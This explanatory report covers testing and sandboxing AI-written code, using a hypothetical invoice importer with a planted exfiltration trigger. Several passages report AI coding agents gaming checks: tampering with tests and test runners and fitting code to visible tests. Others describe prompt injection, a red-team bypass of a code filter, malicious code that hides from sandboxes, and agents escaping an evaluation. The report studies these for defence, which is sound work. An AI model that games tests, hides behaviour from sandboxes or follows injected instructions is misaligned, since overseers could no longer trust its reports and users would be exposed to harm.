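# Testing and simulating AI-written code before production use

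## What is being checked, and how running code reveals it

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers have always tested programs before putting them into production, where real users and real money depend on them, but in recent years AI has been writing more of the code. In April 2026 Google (2026) put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% for the code the company was merging in May. Increasingly, the code is written by a coding agent, a language model that takes a task, edits files, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again on its own. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a set of edits for review before they are merged into the shared code. AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull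 requests, contains 932,791 of them from 116,211 code repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

People do not read code as fast as agents write it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Review took up some of the time that agents saved in writing code. This is why people are interested in checks that a computer can carry out by running the code.

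### From the agent's machine to production

A change, or proposed set of edits, goes through several checks before it reaches users. Stripe's *Minions*, the payments company's account of its in-house agents, describes most of this process. An engineer typically starts an agent from a chat message. The agent works on a fresh cloud machine with no access to the internet or to Stripe's live systems. The machine serves as a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change, contact and consume. Before the code leaves that machine, an automatic step picks suitable linters (tools that look for known mistakes in code) and runs them in under five seconds.

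Continuous integration (CI) then automatically builds and tests each submitted change. Stripe has over three million tests, and CI runs the relevant ones. If some fail and have no automatic fix, the agent gets one more attempt. If the second round fails too, the work goes back to a person, because Stripe sees little to gain from letting a model repeat an expensive test run indefinitely. Work that passes becomes a pull request, which another engineer reviews. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* reports that over 1,300 pull requests a week go through this process with no human-written code. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Stripe engineering manager as saying that people review all of it.

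The code-hosting site GitHub puts the checks in a different order for its own Copilot agent. Before the agent completes a pull request, GitHub scans the new code for security flaws, compares newly added packages with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, searches for passwords and keys left in the text, and has an AI reviewer check the code. By default, CI does not start until a person with write access has looked at the code and pressed a button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that CI jobs may hold access tokens and other secrets, so running untrusted code there is a risk. Waiting for approval also slows the agent down, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to turn off the requirement.

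A gate is a check that must pass before anyone can merge or release a change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reduces the usual merge gate to two conditions: someone other than the author has approved the change, and the required automatic check has passed. Both must happen before the merge and on the exact revision merged, because any edit made after the tests ran is untested. The approver may be a machine, as Manji notes that GitHub's AI reviewer can now submit approvals that count toward the required number.

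Slower tests can run between merge and release, such as long runs on generated inputs or trials against stand-ins for the outside systems the code will use. Google's *Canarying Releases* points out that test environments never match production completely and some defects will get through. The last check is therefore a staged release, in which the operators first give the change to a small share of users or machines, compare that group with the rest, and widen the release only if the measurements stay normal. For example, if a new version fails on 20% of requests, releasing it to 5% of traffic first keeps the overall error rate at 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, instead of 20% while the operators find the problem and roll the change back.

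### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company asks a coding agent for a function that reads a customer's invoice file, totals it and sends a payment request to an outside payment service. The agent delivers an invoice importer that looks tidy and works on the sample file but has four faults.

- Fault A adds refunds to the total instead of subtracting them. A sale of 100 and a refund of 30 come to 130, when they should come to 70.
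- Fault B is in the code that reads the file. Quotation marks enclose pieces of text such as company names, and when a closing mark is missing, the importer goes back to the opening mark at every new line and rereads everything since. With the mark near the top, a file of *n* lines costs about 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 line readings, which grows with the square of the length. If 1,000 lines take a tenth of a second, 100,000 lines take nearly 17 minutes.
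- Fault C pays twice when the payment service answers late. The importer waits a fixed time, receives nothing, treats the request as lost and sends it again. The service had received the original request all along, and it acts on both.
- Fault D sends a copy of the invoice file to an unknown internet address, but only for one particular customer number. For every other customer that piece of code does nothing.

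### Faulty, insecure and malicious code

Faults A and C make the importer faulty, because it does the wrong thing to ordinary customers even when nobody is attacking it. Fault B makes it insecure, because anyone allowed to send an invoice can tie up the system by leaving out one quotation mark. The company might run for years without noticing, since files from honest senders seldom lack one. Fault D is malicious, because somebody made it to do harm. The customer number is its trigger, the condition under which the hidden code acts, and a narrow trigger hides the harm from anyone testing with other numbers.

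An AI writes faulty code for much the same reasons a person does. Sometimes the request omits a detail, such as the fact that this company's files list refunds as positive numbers with the word "refund" beside them, and the model makes a plausible but wrong guess. Other times the model simply makes a mistake. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) provides an unusually full record of such mistakes. One agent, a version of Claude, wrote a small operating system from an empty repository, along with the compiler and other tools to build it. Monperrus then had other agents search the transcript for every defect the first agent encountered. They found 113 in the system itself, 54 of which did not appear in the agent's own notes on its changes. In one, adding two whole numbers returned zero, so a loop that counted upward never ended. In another, typing the letter *b* deleted the previous character.

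Insecure code more often comes from something missing. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) summarises a study by Chong and colleagues in which a model's C programs often lacked bounds checks, which test that data fits the memory set aside for it. Scanners reported 11.2% more security issues in the model's code than in human code on one set of programming puzzles, and 7.1% more on a set of standard algorithms. Livshits also cites Yan and colleagues, who measured rates of vulnerable code between 9.8% and 42.1% across models. Those models predate the current ones, so the exact rates are of limited use now. But the pattern probably arises because requests normally describe what a program should do for an honest user, who is unaffected by a missing defensive check, and that is still true of requests today.

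Even an agent that isn't itself malicious can write malicious code because of something it reads. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a bug report or a comment, and the agent may follow it as if it were part of the task. GitHub strips hidden text from what it passes to its agent and withholds comments written by people without write access. A visible instruction from an account with write access would pass both filters.

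An agent can introduce harmful code without writing it, because programs rely on packages, ready-made code that other people publish, and a package can be poisoned. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) points to work by Spracklen and colleagues on package names that models make up. An attacker can register such a name, publish hostile code under it, and wait for an agent to install it. GitHub's comparison with known malware helps only after somebody has reported the package. The model itself could also be malicious, a possibility Livshits mentions and sets aside. Fault D could have arrived by any of these routes, and a tester looking at the importer might be unable to tell which.

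### Reading, scanning and running

The traditional way to find such faults is to read the code. A reviewer who knows what a refund is could spot Fault A in seconds. Fault C is harder to spot because no single line is wrong. The error lies in how the payment service treats a repeated request, and that service's code belongs to someone else. Fault D may be in a package that no reviewer opens.

In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) concedes that reading code was never foolproof, although some research ranks code review among the more effective ways of catching bugs. Seemann was responding to Robert C. Martin, author of a well-known book on writing readable code, who announced in July 2026 that he no longer read what his agents wrote and relied on tests and other constraints instead. Martin had partly retreated from that position by October. AI review isn't foolproof either. Anthropic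 examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, in code written by skilled engineers, and estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them, which is useful but leaves most of the bugs undetected.

In scanning, or static analysis, a program reads the source code without running it and flags patterns that often indicate problems. Scanning is quick and can examine lines that no test reaches. But it also raises false alarms on correct code, and Livshits adds that it struggles with very large programs. A general-purpose scanner would have no reason to flag Fault A, because adding two numbers is an ordinary operation. It might flag the network call in Fault D, but the source code doesn't show whether that address should receive invoices.

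Running the code produces different evidence because it shows how the packages, the compiler, the settings and the outside service behave together. Of Monperrus's 113 defects, 40 appeared while the agent was building the system and 39 while it was running some part of it, whether in scripted tests, by hand or by looking at the screen. The agent found the remaining 34 by reading its own code, but typically while investigating a nearby failure, so running the code had often shown it where to look. One defect in the assembler, a tool that turns instructions into machine code, affected a feature that none of the small tests used, and it appeared only when the whole machine failed to start. These results come from one session with one model, and nobody knows how many defects remain.

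Running code shows only what happens on the inputs somebody tried. Livshits argues that a program of any size has far too many possible paths to explore, and that when tests miss a security hole, it is often just because they never reached it. For example, if customer numbers have six digits, there are a million of them, so a thousand invoices with different random numbers have one chance in a thousand of including the one that reveals fault D.

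### Test, oracle and coverage

Here is a complete test of the importer's totalling function, in three lines:

```
invoice = [("sale", 100), ("refund", 30)]
result = total(invoice)
assert result == 70
```

The test sets up an input, runs the function on it, and reports a failure unless the result is 70. The line beginning with "assert" is the oracle, which is whatever determines whether a program's behaviour on a given input is correct. With Fault A, the result is 130, so the test correctly fails.

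Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests executes. Suppose the function has two branches, one for sales and one for refunds. A test with only a sale executes half of them and passes despite Fault A. The test above executes both, so its branch coverage is 100%. If its last line checked only that the result is greater than zero, coverage would still be 100%, but a result of 130 would pass. Coverage measures which code ran, so it can't show whether the tests checked the result properly.

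The test depends heavily on the number 70, which is easy to work out for a two-line invoice. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out takes a lot of effort. Researchers call this the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) lists seven sources of an oracle's authority. The 70 might come from a written specification, a person's judgment, a separately written program that does the same job, an earlier version of the importer, the current code and its existing tests, or an AI model's general knowledge of how invoices work. The seventh source is the general expectation that a program should not crash, which requires no expected number.

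An assertion looks the same whichever of these it is based on. If an agent runs the faulty importer, sees 130 and records that as the expected value, the test will pass today and fail when somebody repairs Fault A. Just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed describe oracles that need no specification. Such oracles can be used on code that has none, but they leave people with little to refer to when someone disputes a result.

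Waiting for a crash is the easiest way to find defects, but a poor one. In Monperrus's record, 45 of the 113 defects produced no error message. In the importer, Faults A, C and D all finish normally, and Fault B looks like an ordinary slow run unless someone has set a time limit.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) formally defines the oracle as a function that gives the expected result of a test *t* on a revision *R* of the program. The revision matters because a change may alter the right answer on purpose. For example, 100 might have been correct before the importer handled refunds. The paper also notes that engineers and users can disagree about what is right, and that in practice the author of the pull request decides, whether that author is a person or a machine.

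When an agent writes both a function and its test, the same mistake about refunds can go into both, and the test will pass. Something close to this happened in TinyMonOS. The agent's compiler miscalculated positions in lists of data, but test programs built with it used the same wrong formula to store values and to fetch them, so the errors cancelled and the test passed. The defect appeared only when a program had to read a list placed in memory by the Linux kernel, which the agent had not written.

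## Running the code in a sandbox

Testing a harmful change by running it can cause the harm. If a tester ran the invoice importer on an office laptop and the test file contained the customer number that triggers Fault D, the importer would send a copy of the invoice to the unknown address. Testers therefore run unfamiliar code in a sandbox, which serves two separate purposes. The first is containment, which limits the harm the code can do, even if nobody notices the harmful behaviour. The second is detection, which means learning about the code from what happens during the run. Detection misses any behaviour that doesn't occur in that run, so a sandbox can contain code very well and still reveal little about it.

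### Why filtering the code is not enough

Inspecting code and refusing to run anything dangerous can fail as an alternative to containment. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes one such failure. NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, was examining an internal data analysis tool. A user typed a question in plain English, and a language model turned it into Python code. The tool relied on PandasAI, an outside library, to filter the code for dangerous operations, then ran it straight away.

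The red team bypassed the filter through trusted libraries. These libraries load other libraries, through which the generated code could reach dangerous functions that the filter blocked it from reaching directly. Someone who could type a question could therefore get the model to write code that ran any command on the machine.

An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the library's maintainers released a fix that July. In November NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that bypassed the fix, and the flaw received its public identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025. The maintainers have since added a safety check by a language model, which NVIDIA thinks attackers can also bypass, and an extension that runs the generated code in a container. NVIDIA concludes that filtering is a useful extra layer but that only isolation reliably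 limits the damage. NVIDIA has some interest in this conclusion because it offers sandboxing tools, but the history of fixes and bypasses supports it. A change under test is much like the code in this case, because tests usually run before anyone has decided whether to trust the change.

### The steps of a run

The tester starts with a policy, which lists what the code may read, change, contact and consume. A policy for the importer might look like this:

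```
start from    clean image: operating system, Python, declared packages
read          importer code, sample_invoice.csv
write         /work/out
credentials   a made-up payment key
network       payments.test only
limits        60 seconds, 512 MB of memory, 10 processes
afterwards    save the record, destroy the sandbox
```

A clean image is a stored copy of a disk with the operating system and the packages the program is supposed to need. It matters because a package left over from another project on a developer's machine can hide the fact that the importer never declared it. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a sandbox for commands that agents run and point out that installation legitimately needs network access and write permissions that the tests after it should not keep. The tester can install the packages first and cut the connection before the new code runs. The installation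 needs a sandbox too, because packages can run their own scripts while they install.

Next, the tester grants access only to named files. Default policies are often looser. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sandboxed commands can write to the project directory and a few others, but according to Anthropic's documentation, they can by default read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Sandlock blocks reads and writes outside the paths the user has granted. Write access can be dangerous even without network access. Code that can change a file the computer runs whenever someone opens a terminal can add commands that will later run outside the sandbox.

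Real credentials should stay outside the sandbox. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the key to the code repository is held by a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests. Code in the sandbox has only a limited credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy checks that credential and the request, for example that the code is sending its work only to the permitted branch of the repository, and then attaches the real key. On a developer's own machine, Claude Code can show commands a placeholder and substitute the real value in requests to approved addresses. A made-up key is simpler for the importer's first run, because nothing in the test should make a real payment.

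The sandbox blocks network access except to a short list of addresses. On Linux, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, which checks each hostname against an allowlist that starts empty. By default the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that code may be able to use an approved hostname to reach a different server. Allowing a large site such as github.com also gives the code somewhere to upload data. The importer's list has a single entry, a stand-in for the payment service, which reduces these risks.

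Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Code with unrestricted network access can send out any private file it can read, and code with unrestricted file access can alter the system to gain network access.

Limits on time and memory stop code that would otherwise tie up the machine. If the importer takes 0.1 seconds to process 1,000 lines, as assumed earlier for Fault B, it would reach the 60-second limit at about 1,000 × √(60 / 0.1) ≈ 24,500 lines in a file with a missing quotation mark near the top. Sandlock adds up the memory a program requests and ends the program if the total exceeds the cap. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for code with ordinary bugs, but they rate the Linux kernel's own resource limits (cgroups) as stronger against code meant to exhaust the machine.

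During the run, the sandbox keeps a record:

- The exit status is a number that a program returns when it ends. By convention, zero means success.
- The list of changed files includes everything the code created, altered or deleted. Sandlock can hold all such changes in a separate layer, so that the user can look at them before keeping or discarding them.
- The list of processes shows which other programs the code started.
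- The list of connections shows every address the code tried to reach, including the ones the sandbox blocked.

The sandbox has to store its record of the run where the code can't edit it. The tester then copies the record out and destroys the sandbox, so that nothing left behind can affect the next run.

None of this helps if the sandbox is off, and Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone enables it. Even when it is enabled, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required component is missing. If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, usually after a person or a second model approves. If a team treats the sandbox as a required check, its administrators need to set Claude Code to refuse to start without the sandbox and to forbid retries outside it.

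### Kinds of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Programs use system calls to have the kernel do things such as open files. If the kernel has a flaw, the right sequence of system calls may let a program take over the host, the machine the sandbox runs on, so it matters a lot whether untrusted code can call the host's kernel directly.

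The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng, *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), and *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025). They are only roughly comparable because the machines and starting points differ. Wang and Zheng describe start-up measurements only for their own tool and Docker, the most widely used container software, so their figures for the other systems are best read as approximate.

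| Kind | What it shares with the host | Start-up time | How it fails |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Restrictions on a process (seccomp, Landlock) | The kernel and any files the policy allows | 6 to 30 ms | A kernel flaw, or a policy that allows too much |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | About 300 ms | A kernel flaw, or a careless setting |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, through a small set of calls | About 200 ms | Flaws in gVisor and the host kernel together |
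| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | 30 to 125 ms | A flaw in that program or in the host's support for it |
| WebAssembly or V8 isolate | The kernel, and often a single process | 6 ms for an empty program, about 150 ms for larger ones | A flaw in the runtime, or weak limits on resources |

The lightest option is to restrict the process itself. On Linux, Landlock limits which files and network ports a program may use, and seccomp blocks particular system calls. The program still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in any permitted call can be enough to let it take over the host. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock on these two features and say that it doesn't protect against kernel flaws. Permitting very few calls would help, but it breaks programs. Agache and colleagues note that a trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, while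 a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224.

A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and the network, but the code still runs on the host's kernel. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran 28 probes in each of five sandbox products to see what code inside could learn about the host. Ten probes found real details of the host in the container product, including the serial numbers of its disks, and two did in gVisor. In the three products based on small virtual machines, the probes found a single detail in one and none in the other two. These leaks expose information about the host, but they aren't escapes from the sandbox.

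gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. It runs as an ordinary program and handles the code's system calls itself, making only a limited set of its own calls to the host. gVisor's developers say that an attacker would have to exploit both kernels at once, and the two share no code. This has a cost in speed. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure calculation, but a clear one for programs that do little besides system calls or file operations. Code also can't use a Linux feature that nobody has rewritten for gVisor. And according to gVisor's *Security Model*, it relies on the host for resource limits and for defence against attacks on the processor itself.

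A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Amazon built Firecracker to run code from many customers on the same hardware, and kept it small so there would be less to attack. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose program for running virtual machines. It also runs inside another sandbox in case it has a flaw. Firecracker starts quickly, but this depends on a stripped-down kernel; in Amazon's tests, the standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 ms to the startup time. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that many sandboxes sold for coding agents still share the host's kernel, while Amazon's cloud services and the sandbox providers E2B and Vercel use small virtual machines.

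WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, which a runtime executes under its own safety checks. V8 isolates do a similar job for JavaScript and can hold many separate programs in one process. Agache and colleagues ruled out this type of isolation because Amazon's customers need to run arbitrary Linux programs. Putting several programs in one process also makes it harder to defend against attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers (2025)* found that the WebAssembly runtimes it examined lacked effective limits on a program's use of system resources, a weakness that matters for runaway code, and in some respects did worse than Docker.

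The kind of isolation isn't enough to judge a particular product, because products of the same kind can differ widely. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted how many of 14 system features used in past break-outs the sandboxed code could reach. Among the three virtual-machine products, it could reach 7 in E2B's, which uses Firecracker, and 11 and 12 in the other two. It could reach 5 in gVisor and 11 in the container product. Reaching a feature is still a long way from exploiting it. Updates also varied, and by default E2B's self-hosted version used a Firecracker release that its developers had last changed 399 days earlier.

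Isolation can fail even when experts set it up. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated got out of an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Start-up time matters when an agent runs many short commands. Starting 1,000 commands takes five minutes at 300 ms each, but six seconds at 6 ms. A test before release can start the sandbox once and then run for minutes, so saving a tenth of a second is a poor reason to choose weaker isolation. Wang and Zheng, whose own tool is among the fastest, still recommend small virtual machines for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

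### Containment without detection

Containment is useful even if nobody reads the record. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, covered by InfoQ (2025), describes approval fatigue, in which people who constantly click "approve" may stop looking closely at what they are approving. With the sandbox on, Claude can run commands inside the limits without asking. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The figure comes from one company's staff and counts interruptions, so it is evidence that sandboxing saves attention. It doesn't measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

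A sandbox doesn't stop code from misusing the access its policy allows. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that an agent can still leak any data it can read if the sandbox allows outgoing connections, and can still damage the project's files if they are writable. The importer needs to read an invoice and contact a payment service, so a hostile version could misuse either kind of access.

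Containment also ends when the company releases the change. The importer then runs with real invoices, a real payment key and probably a much more open network. If Fault D did nothing in the sandbox, or did something and nobody looked, it can now cause harm, so a tester needs detection as well as containment.

### The importer's first run

Suppose the tester runs the importer on an ordinary invoice file with 40 sales and no refunds. Every quotation mark has its partner, and the customer number isn't the trigger. A stand-in for the payment service, running beside the sandbox, answers at once. The record might look like this:

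```
exit status      0
time             0.4 s
peak memory      38 MB
files changed    /work/out/payment.json (created)
processes        python importer.py
connections      payments.test (allowed), 1 request
```

The record shows no errors, although all four faults are in the code. Fault A does no damage because there are no refunds to add by mistake. Fault B has no effect because the importer never rereads the file. Fault C occurs only when an answer arrives late, and the stand-in answered on time. The code for Fault D checks the customer number and does nothing because this number doesn't trigger the fault.

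A refund in the file would make the total wrong, but the record would look the same. The sandbox can't check whether the total is correct, because its policy covers only what the code may access.

Fault D is different, because sending the invoice breaks the policy. If the customer number in the test file had been the trigger, the sandbox would have blocked the connection and listed the unknown address in the record. The invoice would have stayed inside, and a tester who read the record would have had reason to look for malice. But with the ordinary file there was nothing to block, so the record is the same as an honest importer's would have been. Hostile code can also look for signs that it is in a sandbox and behave well until it runs outside one. gVisor wouldn't be hard to detect, since Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements show the name "gvisor" in the kernel version that the code sees.

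### What one run can establish

A first run is good at finding faults that appear on almost any input. If the importer needs an undeclared package, Python stops at the line that loads it and names the package. An interface that the model invented, such as a library function that doesn't exist, causes an error as soon as the program tries to use it. Crashes generally produce a non-zero exit status. A program whose memory use keeps growing hits the cap. In Wang and Zheng's test with a 64 MB limit, Sandlock ended the program that tried to exceed it.

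These results cover only the lines that ran. Python doesn't check whether a function exists until it reaches the call, so if the refund code calls an invented function, a run on a file with no refunds won't reveal the mistake. In many other languages, the compiler would catch it before the program started. One quick run also can't show how the importer behaves with thousands of files at once, or after it has been running for a week.

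The sandbox itself can cause a run to fail even when the code is correct. Most database drivers ignore proxy settings, so in Claude Code's sandbox they can't connect even to an approved address, and Docker doesn't work there at all. The error message may look like an ordinary network problem, so it helps to check the record for a blocked request before looking for a bug. If the importer had a legitimate reason to make that request, the tester can add one entry to the policy and rerun the importer. Running the command outside the sandbox would also make the error go away, but it would give untested code the user's full access to the machine.

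## What passing the existing tests shows

A program already in use normally has a test suite that its programmers have built up over time. If a change passes the whole suite in CI, it probably hasn't broken anything those tests check. This is useful because an agent working on one feature can easily damage another. But people wrote most of the tests before the change existed, so a pass may be only weak evidence that the new code works.

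### Whether the tests run the changed code

A test can't find a fault in a line it never executes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to Java and Python projects. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests. The rest relied entirely on the project's existing tests.

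The researchers took 213 Java and 1,664 Python merged pull requests from projects they could build. They removed any test changes the agent had made, ran the whole suite, and recorded which of the changed lines it executed. The existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests they executed none, so the suite's result didn't depend on what the changed lines did.

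In pull requests that included test changes, the agents' own tests raised average coverage of the changed lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. For some of the Java changes, the existing tests already executed every changed line, so coverage could not rise. About three quarters of the Python pull requests that showed no gain added new tests, but those tests exercised other code.

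Error-handling code was among the least tested. The tests missed 81.0% of the new lines in Python's error-handling blocks and 86.0% in Java's, although the Java figure comes from just 43 lines. The importer's code for dealing with a late answer from the payment service is error-handling code, so Fault C is in a place that a typical test suite covers poorly.

These averages may already be out of date. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that in popular projects the share of agents' pull requests touching a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% that July. They didn't measure what the tests covered, and the Python results above show that an added test may never run the new lines. A team can check its own changes with a coverage tool, which can list the changed lines that no test executed.

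### Full coverage with all four faults

Earlier, the importer's totalling function had one branch for sales and another for refunds. Suppose the agent wrote this shorter version instead:

```
def total(invoice):
    result = 0
    for kind, amount in invoice:
        result = result + amount
    return result
```

The function never looks at the kind of entry, so it adds refunds along with sales, which is Fault A. Now suppose the company's suite has no invoice with a refund in it:

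```
invoice = [("sale", 100), ("sale", 50)]
assert total(invoice) == 150
```

This test executes every line of the function and passes. The function is still wrong because it is missing a line, and a coverage tool can only count lines that exist.

The suite can miss the other faults in the same way. An ordinary invoice and a prompt answer didn't trigger them in the sandbox and won't in the suite, even if the tests execute every line behind Faults B and C. If Fault D is in a package, the coverage figure for the importer's own files excludes it, so the suite could report full coverage with all four faults present.

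### Wrong changes that pass

Researchers have measured how often wrong code passes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix, along with older tests that should still pass. The agent doesn't see the tests.

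*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests and used them to regrade the work of the 30 top-ranked agents. A language model first wrote extra tests from the problem report and the fix the developers had accepted. A program then found which nearby lines affect the repaired code or depend on it, and the model wrote tests for any of those lines that no test had executed.

The model then wrote mutants, which are copies of a program with one deliberate fault. These were subtly wrong versions of the reference fix that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each version behaved differently from the reference. When a wrong version also passed the extra tests, the model wrote a new test to reject it. When a version equivalent to the reference failed, the model loosened the test responsible.

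Of 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about one in five) failed the strengthened ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Executing more lines contributed little to these drops. At least one previously passing fix failed the model's initial tests in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised that number only to 198, while adding the mutants raised it to 251.

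A task from the web framework Django shows why. The fix had to send a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it passed 25 fixes that would fail if the password were, for example, a number. The test ran the faulty line, but on an input where the fault made no difference, as the sales-only invoice does with Fault A.

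Two of the researchers examined 100 of the newly rejected fixes by hand. They classed 47% as logic errors, where the fix does the wrong thing, and 35% as incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but overlook others. Most of the rest mixed up types of data or mishandled values at the edge of a range. The agents hadn't seen the tests, so most of these fixes probably passed because the tests were weak, not because the agents tried to exploit them.

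### Correct changes that fail

Making tests stricter creates the opposite risk of rejecting correct code. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 of their strengthened test sets and found 53 that required details specific to the reference fix, which they corrected before the final count. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 in 500 is the share of tasks with a flawed test set, not the share of correct fixes that the tests reject. The main finding doesn't depend on those 53 tasks, since without them the stricter tests still rejected 1,683 fixes, or 15% of the original total.

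The original tests had this problem too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the problems and checked for things the description didn't specify in 18.8%.

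In one case, the tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the developers had fixed three problems together, but the problem report mentioned only one, and agents that fixed that one failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the rate of flawed problems across all 500 is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the full set even if every other problem is sound. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revised version whose makers had to repair or remove 480 of the 731 tasks.

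A company's own test suite may do better than this, because benchmarks apply tests written for one fix to many other fixes. But an old test can easily require something nobody needs, such as the exact wording of an error message, so when a test fails, the reviewer has to work out whether the test or the code is wrong.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a useful rule from an audit of 2,265 coding tasks. The AI auditors couldn't declare an error on judgment alone. To show that a test was wrong, they had to write a reasonable alternative fix and run it to confirm that the test rejected it. To show that a fix was wrong, they had to find an input that broke it. The rule leaves some room for opinion, because somebody still has to decide whether the alternative fix is reasonable.

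### Code shaped to its tests

The code's author can also exploit weak or mistaken tests. An agent that can see the tests usually keeps editing until they all pass. The resulting code may solve the problem or merely produce the expected outputs, and the test results look the same either way. Training can strengthen this habit, because developers often reward a model when its code passes. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

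*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports an automated review of how one of the team's models behaved on coding tasks used in training. In 30.0% of attempts, the model showed signs of fitting its code to the visible tests. It tampered with the tests in 3.69% and with the program that runs them in 8.25%. Attempts with these behaviours passed less often than the overall rate of 60%, while those in which the model found a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time.

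The team then trained a model with a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised shortcuts. On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks passed using a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor was used to measure these shares, so a task passed using a shortcut it missed would be counted as passed without one.

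Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect with held-out tests, which the author of the code cannot see. They gave agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then graded the finished program on both sets:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

The visible tests check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features and add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets, with no gap between the two pass rates. One agent built a database that passed every visible test, including separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows. It passed only 35% of the held-out tests, which combined operations like these, so its gap was 65 percentage points.

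The 30 tasks range from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000, where one program passed every visible test and no held-out test. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size and the gap are only loosely related, because some large programs divide neatly into parts and some small ones don't.

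Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Newer models may do better if gaps have kept shrinking as models get stronger.

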